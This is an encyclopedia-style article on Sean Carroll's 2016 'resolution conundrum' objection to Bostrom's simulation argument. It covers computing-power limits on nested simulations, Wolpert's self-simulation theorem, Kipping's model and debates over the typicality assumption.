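# Sean Carroll's Resolution Conundrum: An Objection to the Simulation Argument

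## The simulation argument and Carroll's objection

The resolution conundrum is an objection to the claim that we probably live in a computer simulation. Simulated civilizations have less computing power than the civilizations simulating them, so a chain of nested simulations ends at a level whose inhabitants can't simulate anyone. Most observers would live at that level. This conflicts with the simulation argument's starting premise that simulating a civilization is easy. The physicist Sean Carroll published the objection in August 2016 in a blog post titled *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*.

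### Bostrom's three propositions

Most of the discussion descends from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?". Bostrom asked what a civilization might do once it had reached a "posthuman" stage, meaning technological maturity and the enormous computing power that comes with it. It might run ancestor simulations, which re-create its own history, or variations on that history, with conscious people inside. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates the conclusion of the paper. At least one of these propositions is true:

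1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. A civilization that does reach that stage will almost certainly not run ancestor simulations in any great number.
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument is Bostrom's case for this three-way claim, while the simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. As Bostrom points out, a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that civilizations die out early or that the survivors have no interest in simulating their ancestors.

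The reasoning behind the three-way claim is mostly counting. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the formula in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds. Let P be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that survive to become posthuman, I the fraction of those that take an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains as many people as an unsimulated history does, then the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

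P × I × N / (P × I × N + 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a thousand survives, that one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations, and that each interested civilization runs a billion of them. The product is 1,000, and the fraction is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Bostrom thinks N would be very large. In *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of Carroll's podcast, he told Carroll that a mature civilization could run thousands upon thousands of complete human histories in about a minute, using a tiny fraction of 1% of its computing power. With N that large, simulated people are the overwhelming majority unless P or I is extremely small. A tiny P gives proposition 1, and a tiny I gives proposition 2.

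The formula does not show that simulated people have experiences. For that, Bostrom assumes what he calls substrate-independence, the view that consciousness requires a certain structure of computation, which either neurons or computer chips can carry out. He does not argue for this assumption, but he told Carroll that he took it to be the majority opinion among philosophers of mind, computer scientists and physicists. Anyone who rejects it can reject the simulation argument, because simulations would then add no conscious people to the count.

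The last step of the simulation argument goes from "most people with experiences like ours live in simulations" to "we probably do". In Chalmers's formulation, if I am certain that a fraction x of the beings with experiences like mine live in simulations, then my confidence that I live in one should also be x. I can't tell from my experience which of these beings I am, so I go by the proportions. Bostrom stressed to Carroll that his argument uses this kind of reasoning, about one's own place among a set of observers, only at this step.

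Chalmers, who is broadly sympathetic to the argument, thinks its conclusion should be stated differently. In his view, the premises support high confidence that either something stops simulated people from becoming the majority or we are simulated people ourselves. They do not strictly yield "either proposition 1, or proposition 2, or we should be almost certain that we live in a simulation". He calls the possible obstacles "sim blockers" and thinks Bostrom's list of two is too short. For example, simulations might take too much computing power. Bostrom assumes they would not, while Chalmers would add this possibility to the conclusion as a further alternative. This difference affects how much an objection about computing power can damage the argument.

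### How the objection arose

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, made a much blunter claim on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology industry event in California. According to The Washington Times (2016), he reasoned that video games had consisted of two rectangles and a dot forty years earlier, whereas millions of people now played together in photo-realistic worlds that improved every year. He concluded that games would become indistinguishable from reality and would run on billions of devices. Musk put the odds that we live in base reality, the one world that is not simulated, at "one in billions". The Conversation's *Elon Musk says we're probably living in a computer simulation* wrongly stated that Bostrom had reached the same conclusion in 2003. Musk assumed that civilization would continue and that people would keep making such games, and so asserted something close to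 proposition 3 by itself.

That August the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which supports research on the foundations of physics, held *If a Tree Falls*, a conference on events and observers, in Banff, Canada. Its programme lists a free public evening of "speed dating" with scientists at the Banff Public Library on Friday 19 August. According to Carroll, a few scientists and philosophers sat at tables, and the visitors changed tables every twenty minutes. Chalmers had chosen to talk about whether we live in a simulation.

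One of the younger people at Carroll's table made the observation that led to the objection. Simulated civilizations could run simulations of their own, but each would have less computing power than the civilization simulating it, so worlds further down would have lower resolution. However powerful the top civilization was, there would be a bottom level that couldn't simulate realistic civilizations. Carroll credits the visitor with this point and presents the conundrum he drew from it as his own suggestion. His post appeared three days later, on 22 August.

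Level 1 consists of the simulations run directly in base reality, level 2 consists of the simulations run by people at level 1, and so on. A nested simulation is one run by people who are themselves simulated. Resolution is the amount of detail a simulation computes, which is separate from its size, its duration and the number of minds it contains. The bottom level is the level whose inhabitants lack the computing power to simulate conscious people. A childless simulation is one in which nobody ever simulates conscious people. It can lie at any level, since its inhabitants may have the power to do so but never use it.

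Terms for the levels vary. Scott Alexander's blog post *The View From Ground Level*, an early response to Carroll, uses "ground level" for the bottom level, whereas Bostrom uses "basement" for base reality. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, numbers the levels in the order used here but speaks of ascending through them.

### The seven-step argument

Carroll first writes out the case he means to attack. *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* gives it in seven steps, which in paraphrase run as follows:

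1. We can easily imagine creating many simulated civilizations.
2. Anything so easy to imagine probably happens, at least somewhere in the universe.
3. So, over the lifetime of our universe, there are probably many simulated civilizations, and enough of them that simulated people far outnumber people like us.
4. It is just as easy to imagine that our own universe is one of many that some higher civilization is simulating.
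5. Where there are many observers, perhaps of some specified type, we should assume that we are typical of them.
6. A typical observer probably lives in a simulation, at one level or another, and not in the top-level civilization.
7. So we probably live in a simulation.

Steps 1 to 3 concern simulations that our universe might come to contain. Step 4 introduces the possibility that our universe is itself a simulation run by someone else. Step 5 is the typicality assumption that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from some set of observers, called the reference class. Carroll leaves this class open with the parenthetical "some specified type", whereas Bostrom limits his to people with experiences like ours.

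The first premise shifts slightly during the post. In the list, it is that simulated civilizations are easy to imagine. Near the end, Carroll describes it as the claim that simulations are easy to perform. These are different claims, and premise 2 provides the step from imagining simulations to performing them.

Carroll grants all seven steps for the sake of argument, then adds the observation from Chalmers's table that the hierarchy of simulations ends with a set of simulated people who cannot run effective simulations themselves. On the seven-step argument's existing assumption that civilizations able to build simulations usually build many, the population grows at each level down, and the great majority of observers live at the last one. The typicality assumption was meant to support the conclusion that we probably live in a simulation, but it now implies more specifically that we probably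 live at the lowest level.

People at the bottom level cannot simulate a civilization. The argument starts from the idea that simulating a civilization is not so hard to imagine, but it leads to the conclusion that we should be unable to do it. Carroll calls this a contradiction and infers that one of the premises must be false.

An argument of this form shows that a set of claims cannot all be true, but not which to give up. The set here also includes a claim that is not in the numbered list, namely that the hierarchy has a lowest level. A defender of the seven-step argument could try to avoid the contradiction by denying that claim.

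### What Carroll claimed

Carroll provisionally accepts the argument's premises and derives from them that we live at the bottom level, to show that the premises lead to trouble. He doesn't believe that conclusion himself. His post also doesn't claim that we live in base reality, or that nobody could ever simulate a conscious person.

Carroll finds premise 1 "a bit questionable" and rejects premise 5 as "more or less completely without justification". He cites the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki for the point that calling ourselves typical assumes that typical observers resemble us. The conundrum itself needs premise 5, because without it we can't infer anything about where we live from where most observers live. Carroll is therefore using the typicality assumption against people who accept it. If he is right to reject it, the seven-step argument fails at step 5 even without the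 conundrum.

The result did not surprise Carroll. He remarks that arguments from typicality often place nearly all observers in a small part of the range of possibilities, which may look nothing like our situation, and that cosmologists who reason about many universes have met the same difficulty. He also doubted that he was the first to think of the objection and expected specialists to have standard responses to it.

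Carroll has since put the worry another way. In *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of Carroll's podcast, Chalmers observed that if universes simulate simpler universes, which simulate still simpler ones, most universes would be very simple. He added that he might have heard the point from Carroll, who agreed that he had made it. If the point is right, the complexity of our universe is some evidence against the simulation hypothesis. Carroll similarly argued to Bostrom that low-resolution simulations are easier to run, so most observers should find themselves in the crudest versions of reality.

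In these later podcast remarks, Carroll compares the world we see with the world a typical simulated person would see, and alleges only a poor fit with observation. In 2016 he based his objection on what the inhabitants of a world can do, and alleged a contradiction within the seven-step argument. Someone could accept either objection without the other. In the conversation with Bostrom, Carroll described himself as agnostic about the question.

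### The target

Carroll aims the conundrum at what he calls "the standard simulation argument", by which he means the claim that we probably live in a simulation, not just that we might. His post links to Bostrom's website without naming him, but the seven steps are not Bostrom's argument. They contain nothing that corresponds to propositions 1 and 2. Premise 2, that anything so easy to imagine will probably happen somewhere, rules out both possibilities. This leaves the simulation hypothesis as the only conclusion, as in Musk's reasoning.

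Readers have sometimes confused the simulation argument with the conclusion that we live in a simulation. Alexander's response begins by saying that Carroll argues "that the simulation argument is false", though he warned that he might be summarizing it badly. Harris is more careful and notes that Bostrom does not straightforwardly defend the conclusion that we live in a simulation. By Harris's account, Bostrom gave the hypothesis a probability of around 20% in 2005, and Chalmers gave it about 25% in 2022. Neither figure makes the hypothesis probable. In his FAQ, Bostrom now refers to a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number, and he declined to answer when Carroll asked him directly whether we are probably in a simulation. Judging by those estimates, the two philosophers most closely associated with the idea do not assert the claim that Carroll's conundrum attacks.

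Bostrom's argument could therefore survive even if the objection succeeds. If the conundrum shows that there are not vast numbers of simulated people, because civilizations collapse too early or do not care to make them, then proposition 1 or proposition 2 is true and the three-way claim stands. But if even a mature civilization could not simulate conscious people, Bostrom's assumption about future technology would be wrong, although Chalmers's broader version would include this as one more sim blocker. If the typicality assumption is at fault, the argument's survival depends largely on whether Bostrom's narrower rule about people with experiences like ours has the same fault.

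The conundrum works even against the seven-step argument only if computing power shrinks from each level to the next until some level cannot simulate anyone. Most observers must also live at that level, and we must have reason to think that we do too. Finally, our living there must contradict the premise that simulating a civilization is easy.

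## Whether simulations inside simulations must run out of computing power

A computer inside a simulation is part of the simulated world, so the machine running that world must also carry out every operation of that computer. Daniel Kerr, in a comment under *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A player can build a working Game of Life from patterns inside a larger one. Each inner cell takes up many outer cells, so if the outer grid is finite, the inner grid must have fewer cells. Similarly, simulated people can use only part of the computing power of the machine that runs their world, because some of it goes to computing their brains and surroundings.

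### An illustrative budget

Suppose that a simulation run in base reality uses 10⁴² operations, and that simulating a complete human history takes 10³⁶. Suppose also that the inhabitants of any simulation control a thousandth of the operations used to run it, and that they use all of these to run one further simulation.

| Level | Operations that go into the world | Operations its people control | Complete histories they could run |
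|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴² | 10³⁹ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10³⁹ | 10³⁶ | 1 |
| 3 | 10³⁶ | 10³³ | 0 |

The people of level 3 do not have enough computing power to simulate another history, so level 3 is the bottom. The thousandth is arbitrary, but the other two figures come from Bostrom (2003), *Are you living in a computer simulation?* Bostrom cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, so the total in the example is what such a machine could do in one second. He estimates that simulating human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain.

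Those factors multiply to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷, about fifteen times the range Bostrom gives. With the corrected upper figure, the people of level 2 would not have enough computing power to simulate a history either, and the chain would stop one level sooner. Bostrom remarks, correctly, that an error of several orders of magnitude would matter little to his argument, since he needs only a great many simulations at level 1, but the depth of a chain is more sensitive to such errors.

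In general, if base reality uses B operations and the inhabitants of each simulated world control a fraction f of the operations that run it, the people of level n control B × fⁿ operations. The bottom is the first level where this is less than a simulation requires. Depth therefore grows slowly with computing power, and in the example, a thousand times as many operations adds one level. If the planet-sized computer worked on the simulation for a billion years instead of a second, the bottom would move only from level 3 to level 8.

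Running many simulations also makes the chain shorter. If the people of level 1 divided their 10³⁹ operations among a thousand simulated histories, each would receive 10³⁶ and its people would control 10³³, so level 2 would be the bottom.

### What has to shrink

Simulators with less computing power could reduce the detail, but they could also simulate a smaller region, a shorter period or fewer people, or run the simulation more slowly, and these options have different limits.

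The inhabitants of a slow simulation could not notice that it was slow, because their thoughts and clocks would slow down together. Suppose that each level runs a thousand times slower than the level above. One second at level 3 then takes about 32 years in base reality, and one second at level 6 takes about 32 billion years. Simulations with too few operations per second can therefore take more time instead, which can postpone the bottom level for as long as the computers in base reality keep running.

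Simulating fewer minds also reduces the number of operations needed. At Bostrom's upper figure, a single 50-year life takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The people of level 3 in the example could therefore simulate more than six million lifetimes, although not a whole human history. If the same shares continued, the people of level 5 could simulate six lifetimes, and those of level 8 could simulate ten seconds of one mind. Level 3 is therefore the bottom only for complete histories. But a world with six inhabitants would be unlikely to build the computers needed for another level, so a chain of simulating civilizations would probably end well before the operations ran out.

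Bostrom saves computing power mainly by simulating only enough detail that the inhabitants notice nothing odd. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars in very compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looks. Human senses take in about 10⁸ bits a second, so simulating sensory input takes little computing power compared with the 10¹⁴ or more operations a second that a brain requires. Bostrom concludes that most of the computing power would probably go to simulating brains.

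This greatly reduces the computing power a simulation needs but doesn't remove the limit, because the brains must still be simulated at whatever level they exist. Bostrom also makes an exception for computers. People design them to use unobserved microscopic processes and then check the results, so a simulator may have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements. He thinks this isn't a problem at present, because all our computers together have negligible power by the standards of a mature civilization. He adds in a footnote that simulating our machines could eventually take more computing power than simulating our nervous systems.

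A simulator might try to save computing power by faking the output of a nested simulation. People at level 1 would see convincing pictures of a civilization on their screens, but the machine in base reality would compute no brains for it. The nested simulation would then contain no conscious people, so there would be no level 2. If consciousness requires the right computation, as Bostrom assumes, the machine in base reality has to perform that computation for every simulated person, at every level.

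### Could our descendants be simulating us?

In his February 2024 blog post *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the loss of computing power to reason about who could be simulating us. Our descendants' computers will have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate should be smaller than ours, in the sense that fewer bits and operations suffice to describe them. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us should live in a universe larger than the one we see. They would then be inhabitants of that larger universe, not our descendants. Since the popular argument starts from what our descendants could do, Aaronson thinks it is "sawing off the branch it's sitting on".

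Carroll's objection assumes that our universe contains about as much as it appears to, though it does not require a bottom level. If faraway galaxies are little more than images, a civilization in a universe the size of the one we observe could have enough computing power to simulate our world, and our simulators could be people much like our descendants. Aaronson calls this way around the objection "metaphysically confusing" but does not argue that it fails. Sabine, a commenter on his post, asks how a program could give consistent results for everything its inhabitants might observe or test without simulating the whole universe. Bostrom's answer is that the simulators could watch for errors, then edit the memories of anyone who noticed one or rerun the last few seconds. This would take enormous skill, but it would not require simulating the physics in more detail.

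Aaronson's objection is weaker against Carroll's seven steps than against Bostrom's ancestor simulations, because Carroll's step 4 refers only to some higher civilization, which could live in a larger universe with different laws.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimated the energy and computing power needed to simulate our universe from inside one with the same physics. Encoding the visible universe in full detail would take 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs of energy, but it contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸. His least demanding case covers only the Earth, in just enough detail to track the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded passing through it. Even a black hole working as the fastest possible computer would need about 14 million years to compute one second of this simulation. By Vazza's figures, that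 second takes more than 10⁸² operations, whereas Bostrom's figure for all of human history is 10³⁶. Bostrom replies that critiques of this kind miss the point because they assume a fully comprehensive simulation. On his account, a simulator would not have to follow a neutrino through the Earth and could instead supply a plausible reading at the detector. Vazza's estimate is therefore good evidence that a universe like ours could not contain a full copy of itself, but it does not rule out the less detailed simulations that Bostrom has in mind.

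### Whether the decline could level off

Phil Koop pointed out in another comment under Carroll's post that computing power could fall at every level without ever running out. He thought a bottom level was plausible but not logically necessary, because resources might shrink by less at each level and approach some limit above zero.

Computing power could stay above a fixed minimum at every level if each level controlled a large enough share of the operations that go into its world. Suppose the people of level 1 control half of these operations, those of level 2 three quarters, those of level 3 seven eighths, and so on. Level 2 then receives 1/2 of what level 1 received, level 3 receives 3/8 and level 4 receives 21/64. The amounts keep falling but stay above about 0.288 of the original. Shares this large are not absurd for an advanced civilization, given Bostrom's remark that simulating its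 machines might come to take more computing power than simulating its brains.

However, operations used to run the inhabitants' computers can't also be used to simulate the inhabitants themselves. The remainder has to simulate their brains and surroundings, and in this series the remainder does approach zero. It is 1/2 of the original amount at level 1, 1/8 at level 2 and 3/64 at level 3. If the original amount is 10⁴² operations and each history takes 10³⁶, the remainder first becomes too small for a complete history at level 19.

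Other shares would give a longer but still finite chain. A total of 10⁴² operations is enough for at most a million histories at 10³⁶ operations each, counting all levels together, so at most a million levels can each contain a complete history. The same reasoning applies to single minds or moments of experience, provided that each requires some minimum number of operations. Koop is right that the decline alone does not imply a bottom level, but there must be one if base reality can perform only a finite total of operations and the number needed to simulate a conscious person cannot become arbitrarily small.

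### Wolpert's self-simulating universe

David Wolpert (2024) challenges the argument more radically in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. He cites Carroll's post for the argument that each level must be computationally weaker than the one above, and says his theorem disproves this. He therefore considers objections like Koop's, about the decline levelling off, moot because there need not be a decline. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the paper for general readers, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), also reports that simulations do not have to degrade and that infinite chains of them are consistent with the theory.

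Wolpert's proof starts from two assumptions about a universe. The first is his version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine could compute the universe's future state from its initial state. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows fixed rules and never runs out of memory. The second assumption reverses the thesis and says that the universe contains a computer that can do whatever any Turing machine can do. It follows almost immediately that a universe satisfying the second assumption can simulate any universe satisfying the first.

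A universe that satisfies both should be able to simulate itself. The apparent obstacle is that the computer would have to simulate a universe containing that same computer, which is itself running the simulation, and so on. Its program would seem to need to contain a complete description of itself before it could start.

Wolpert overcomes this with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about what programs can do. Take any computable procedure Q with two inputs. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e which, given an input x, produces whatever Q produces from x and the code of e itself:

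e(x) = Q(x, e).

A program can use its own code as data without containing an infinite series of copies. Wolpert lets x be the initial state of everything outside the computer, and Q be the procedure that computes the state of the whole universe after a chosen time t from x and the computer's program. The theorem implies that some program computes the whole universe at time t, including the computer running it. The simulated universe follows the same laws from the same starting point, so it also contains a computer running the same simulation. Each level is a copy of the one above it, with equally detailed physics and an equally capable computer.

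Wolpert proves that the copies do lag behind, since the computer always finishes calculating the state at time t after time t. If it finished by then, its memory at time t would have to hold a description of both the outside world and that same memory, and this description would be longer than the memory's contents. Time in his model advances in whole steps, so each level is at least one step behind the level above. An infinite chain therefore requires unlimited time, because in a base reality that lasts a million steps, at most a million levels could begin to run.

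It also requires unlimited memory. Wolpert takes the environment outside the computer to be finite, but he allows the computer's memory to grow by any finite amount, any number of times, like a laptop that its owner can keep extending. Without this allowance, the result fails, because a universe made up of a computer and anything else that can vary has more possible states than the computer alone. A computer with fixed memory therefore cannot have a separate state for each possible state of the universe, and so cannot meet Wolpert's definition of simulating it.

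Wolpert and Carroll therefore measure computing power differently. Wolpert shows that a simulated computer can solve the same problems as the computer running it, given enough memory and time. Carroll's argument concerns how much computing the simulation's inhabitants can actually do. Wolpert leaves open how much time and memory the simulations would need, and suggests studying which universes could simulate each other quickly enough. He also notes that cosmology may prevent our universe from containing a computer of the kind he assumes, and that quantum mechanics might rule out self-simulation because unknown quantum states cannot be copied. His theorem refutes the claim that every level must, as a matter of logic, be weaker than the one running it. It does not extend to a base reality with finite resources, where the argument from limited computing power still holds.

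Nobody knows whether base reality is finite in this way. If we are simulated, the limits that physicists find in our universe may not apply to the universe that contains the computer. So when Bostrom predicts that most civilizations will never run simulations of their own, he makes an exception for a base reality that allows infinite computation. A defender of the seven-step argument can use the same exception to deny that the hierarchy has a lowest level. But this defense assumes that base reality has unlimited computing power, which none of the seven steps supports.

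## Where most observers would live, and whether we should expect to be among them

Even if the chain of simulations has a bottom level, most people might not live there. Carroll assumed that the population grows at each level down, but more simulations do not always mean more people, because the simulations may also get smaller.

### Kipping's count of worlds

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, worked out the numbers for a simple model. Base reality is generation 1 and runs λ simulations, which make up generation 2. A fraction p of these worlds run simulations of their own, again λ each. The pattern repeats down to a last generation G, which is the bottom level. From generation 2 onwards, generation g contains

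pᵍ⁻² × λᵍ⁻¹

worlds, so each generation is pλ times as large as the one before. If pλ is large, the last generation holds about 1 − 1/(pλ) of all worlds. With λ = 100, p = 0.5 and G = 5, the numbers are as follows.

| Generation | Level | Worlds | Worlds that run simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base reality | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 3 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
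| 5 | 4 | 12,500,000 | 0 |

The last generation contains 98% of the worlds, as Carroll's reasoning would suggest.

Kipping knows that computing power shrinks with each generation. He keeps λ and p constant anyway, because civilizations with less power could run coarser or smaller simulations rather than fewer of them, and because simulated people modelled on their makers may have similar motives. He thinks we know too little to justify a more complicated model.

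However, the 98% is a share of worlds, and it is also the share of people only if worlds in every generation have the same average population. A world that splits its computing budget among 100 simulations can give each at most a hundredth of it. If each simulated world also had a hundredth of the population of the world running it, the last generation would hold only about 7% of all simulated people, and generation 2 would hold more than half.

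These shares also apply only if somebody runs such simulations. Kipping gives equal prior odds to this hypothesis and to the alternative that nobody ever does. The probability that we live in a simulation is then just under 50%, however many simulations there are, mostly because he starts with equal odds.

### Counting minds on a fixed budget

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris makes a similar inference about people. If the inhabitants of level 1 are as able and willing to run simulations as those of base reality, level 2 should outnumber level 1 by about as much as level 1 outnumbers base reality. Harris adds that limits on computing power may disrupt this pattern, and doubts that we can reliably estimate how much.

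People in base reality use none of the simulating computer's operations, so creating level 1 takes nothing away from them. But every operation used for a mind at level 2 is unavailable for minds at level 1.

Suppose that a fraction f of the operations spent on each level goes to the level below, and that every mind takes the same number of operations to simulate, including its share of the surroundings. Level k then gets fᵏ⁻¹ times as many operations as level 1, and has fᵏ⁻¹ times as many minds. With f = 0.1, about 90% of simulated people live at level 1, 9% at level 2 and 0.9% at level 3. The number of simulations each civilization runs doesn't change these percentages, because ten thousand small worlds have to share the same number of operations as ten large ones.

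The bottom level's one advantage is that it passes no operations on to further simulations. If every civilization above it passed on nine tenths of its world's operations, the bottom of a three-level chain would hold 81% of simulated people. But when civilizations pass on less than half, the deepest level dominates only if the operations needed per mind fall by a larger factor than the operations available. If they pass on a tenth (f = 0.1), each mind would have to take about ten times fewer operations at each level than at the level above.

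Lower resolution could reduce the computation needed for each mind, but perhaps not by enough. If brains take up most of the computation, as Bostrom expects, then removing their surroundings would reduce the total by less than half. Simplifying the brains might help more, but even going from the top to the bottom of Bostrom's range of estimates for a brain would reduce the computation only by a factor of a thousand, enough to offset three tenfold cuts in available computing power. The deepest level could still contain most observers in a longer chain of simulations if consciousness needs far less computation than Bostrom supposes, but nobody knows the minimum it needs.

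Paul Torek, in a comment under *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, suggested that levels with less computing power would have briefer simulations instead of coarser ones. Their civilizations would seem to be on the way to simulating others until somebody switched them off. Where most observers live could then depend on whether we count people or experience. A hundred one-year simulations of a billion people contain a hundred billion people, but only as much experience as a billion people have in a century. Most people could therefore live at the bottom level while most experience occurred further up. Experience seems the better measure for judging where we are now, since a longer life contains more moments at which to ask the question.

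### The deepest level and childless simulations

Most simulated worlds could be childless (running no simulations of their own) even if few of them are at the deepest level. Exactly one world runs each simulated world, so if every simulating world runs λ simulations, there are λ simulated worlds for each simulating one. About (λ − 1)/λ of all worlds are then childless, or 99% when λ = 100. Kipping derives the same fraction for a hierarchy with many generations.

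Suppose that p is 0.01 instead of 0.5, so that only one simulated world in a hundred runs simulations. Each generation from 2 to 5 then has 100 worlds. Of the 401 worlds in total, 397 are childless, but only 100 of those are in the last generation. The other 297 are in earlier generations, where there is enough computing power for further simulations but civilizations die out too early or never choose to run them.

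Carroll's contradiction requires most people to live where they are unable to run simulations. Alexander's argument in *The View From Ground Level* doesn't establish this. He divides universes into those that can simulate others and those that can't, and reasons that most can't, since every universe that can simulate others can run many that can't. But this count shows only that most simulated worlds never run simulations.

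Again, most worlds are childless, but most people may not live in them, because a civilization that survives long enough to run simulations may also have a far larger population than one that dies early. With λ = 100, the simulating worlds would need an average population about 99 times that of the childless ones to contain half of all people.

Kipping also treats the fact that we have not simulated anyone as evidence that our world is childless. His hierarchy includes every world that will ever exist, so a childless world in his formula is one that never runs a simulation, but we know only that ours has not run one yet.

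### Cheap simulations and useful ones

On his podcast in August 2020, Carroll suggested to Bostrom that most observers should live in "the clunkiest versions of reality". Bostrom replied that simulators would weigh benefits as well as costs. If their most common purposes required more than the minimum resolution, most observers of our kind would live in simulations above that minimum. Carroll was unsure, and expected our own first simulations to be crude.

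Bostrom's reply works only if simulators favor detailed simulations strongly enough to outweigh the extra computing that each mind in them requires. Suppose that simulators spend 99% of their computing on detailed simulations and 1% on crude ones, but that a mind in a crude simulation takes a thousandth as much computing. The crude simulations would still contain about ten times as many minds. But if most of the computing goes to simulating brains, a crude world with fully conscious people in it can't run on a thousandth of the computing.

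This exchange was about the resolution of simulations, not how deeply they are nested. A civilization in base reality could run crude simulations directly, so even if most people lived in crude worlds, they might all be at level 1.

### Whether we are typical

Even if most people live at the bottom level, we can infer that we probably do too only if we assume that we are typical. Bostrom gave Carroll an example where this kind of reasoning seems right. A hundred people are each in a closed cubicle. Ninety of the cubicles are blue on the outside and 10 are red. Each person should give their own cubicle a 10% chance of being red, and if everybody bets that way, the group does as well as it can. Carroll accepted this but worried that it was a poor analogy for the real world.

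Carroll explains why in his blog post *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*. He calls typicality a sensible assumption for a group whose members are all basically the same, but sees no reason to assume it in a mixed group when we know something about our own situation. The people in the cubicles know nothing that sets them apart from one another, whereas people in a hierarchy of simulations may live in very different worlds, and we know a great deal about ours.

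Carroll calls the assumption that we are typical "a fake kind of humility." The phrase is his own, but he cites *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) in support. Hartle and Srednicki imagine two theories about life in the solar system. Theory A predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, while theory B predicts that there are none. Someone who assumes that we are typical might argue that we would probably be jovians if theory A were true, so theory B is more likely. If theory A predicts a thousand jovians for every human, and the theories start out equally likely, this reasoning makes theory B about 99.9% probable before anyone has looked at Jupiter.

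Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake the selection fallacy. If there are H humans and J jovians, the argument multiplies the probability of a theory's prediction by H/(H + J), the chance of drawing a human at random. That would be correct if somebody had drawn one being at random from the solar system and found a human, but nobody did. Humans just noticed that they exist. Hartle and Srednicki point out that they are both human, and that it would be absurd to square the factor because of this, as if there had been two independent draws.

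They propose judging each theory only by how probable it is, if the theory is true, that our data exist somewhere. Other observers matter only if they have exactly the same data. By this rule, a large population at the bottom level gives us no reason to think we belong to it.

Carroll compares the conundrum to the youngness paradox, which arises when cosmologists count observers up to a given time in an endlessly inflating universe. New regions form so fast that nearly all observers counted this way live in regions much younger than ours. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, take the paradox as a reason to reject that way of counting, but still defend a form of typicality.

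Bostrom's main defence of typicality is that science seems to need it. He asked Carroll to consider two theories about the radiation left over from the early universe. One puts its average temperature at about 2.7 kelvin, which matches our measurements, and the other puts it at 3.1. If the universe is large enough, chance fluctuations will lead some observers to measure 2.7 and others 3.1, whichever theory is true. Both theories then predict that somebody will measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody does can't favour either. Our measurement favours the first theory only if we assume that we probably see what most observers see.

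Carroll accepted this consequence, saying that if both universes are large enough to contain an observer just like him, he could not judge between them. He called this the "least presumptuous" position. Bostrom replied that our universe probably is that large, and that he still thinks we can learn something about it from astronomy. Carroll seemed to agree, but did not explain how this fits with his answer.

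Hartle and Srednicki's rule causes serious problems for ordinary experiments too. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), the rule would prevent us from rejecting a theory until we knew how many other laboratories there were, since with enough of them even a very improbable result would occur somewhere. Building another laboratory would make the results from both less conclusive. Don Page takes a more moderate view in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory can be true even if it makes us atypical. He thinks this only lowers the probability that the theory gives to our observations, so a theory that was plausible enough to begin with can still end up more probable than its rivals.

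### Limiting the comparison to people with our evidence

Azhar and colleagues avoid the problem raised by the jovian example by using a much narrower reference class. They assume we are typical only of observers in the same "subjective state", meaning those who believe exactly what we believe about ourselves and our surroundings. Humans and jovians have different experiences, so neither should reason as if picked at random from both groups. Azhar and colleagues count observers at particular instants, so a longer life counts for more than a shorter one.

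They also reject the claim that such reasoning requires a random selection. Suppose that an experimenter makes five copies of a sleeping person, destroys the original, and puts the copies in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each copy also receives a number from 1 to 5 by a random draw. Only the second number is random, but a copy who has seen neither has the same reason in both cases to give each possible number a one-in-five chance. If the experimenter repeats the procedure a hundred times, copying every copy again, and the copies win $10 for each correct guess and lose $1 for each wrong one, 99.77% of the final copies come out ahead, whichever kind of number they guess.

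Carroll appears to accept typicality in cases like this. In a comment under Jacques Distler's blog post *Zombies* (2013), Srednicki wrote that Carroll, in his argument about Boltzmann brains (brains that form by random fluctuation and have false memories), assumed we are equally likely to be any of the observers with our current data. This fits the exception Carroll later made for groups whose members are all basically the same. Srednicki regarded even Carroll's assumption as optional, since no underlying theory implies it.

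Bostrom told Carroll that a class of observers with exactly our evidence is too narrow. Everyone in it has already measured 2.7 kelvin, so the measurement can't distinguish the two theories. Azhar and colleagues address this by proposing that we judge old evidence from a time before anyone had it, using the larger class of people who shared our evidence up to then. Bostrom suggested a class of intermediate size, which might leave out posthumans because their situation differs so much from ours. For example, they know that humanity survived the 21st century.

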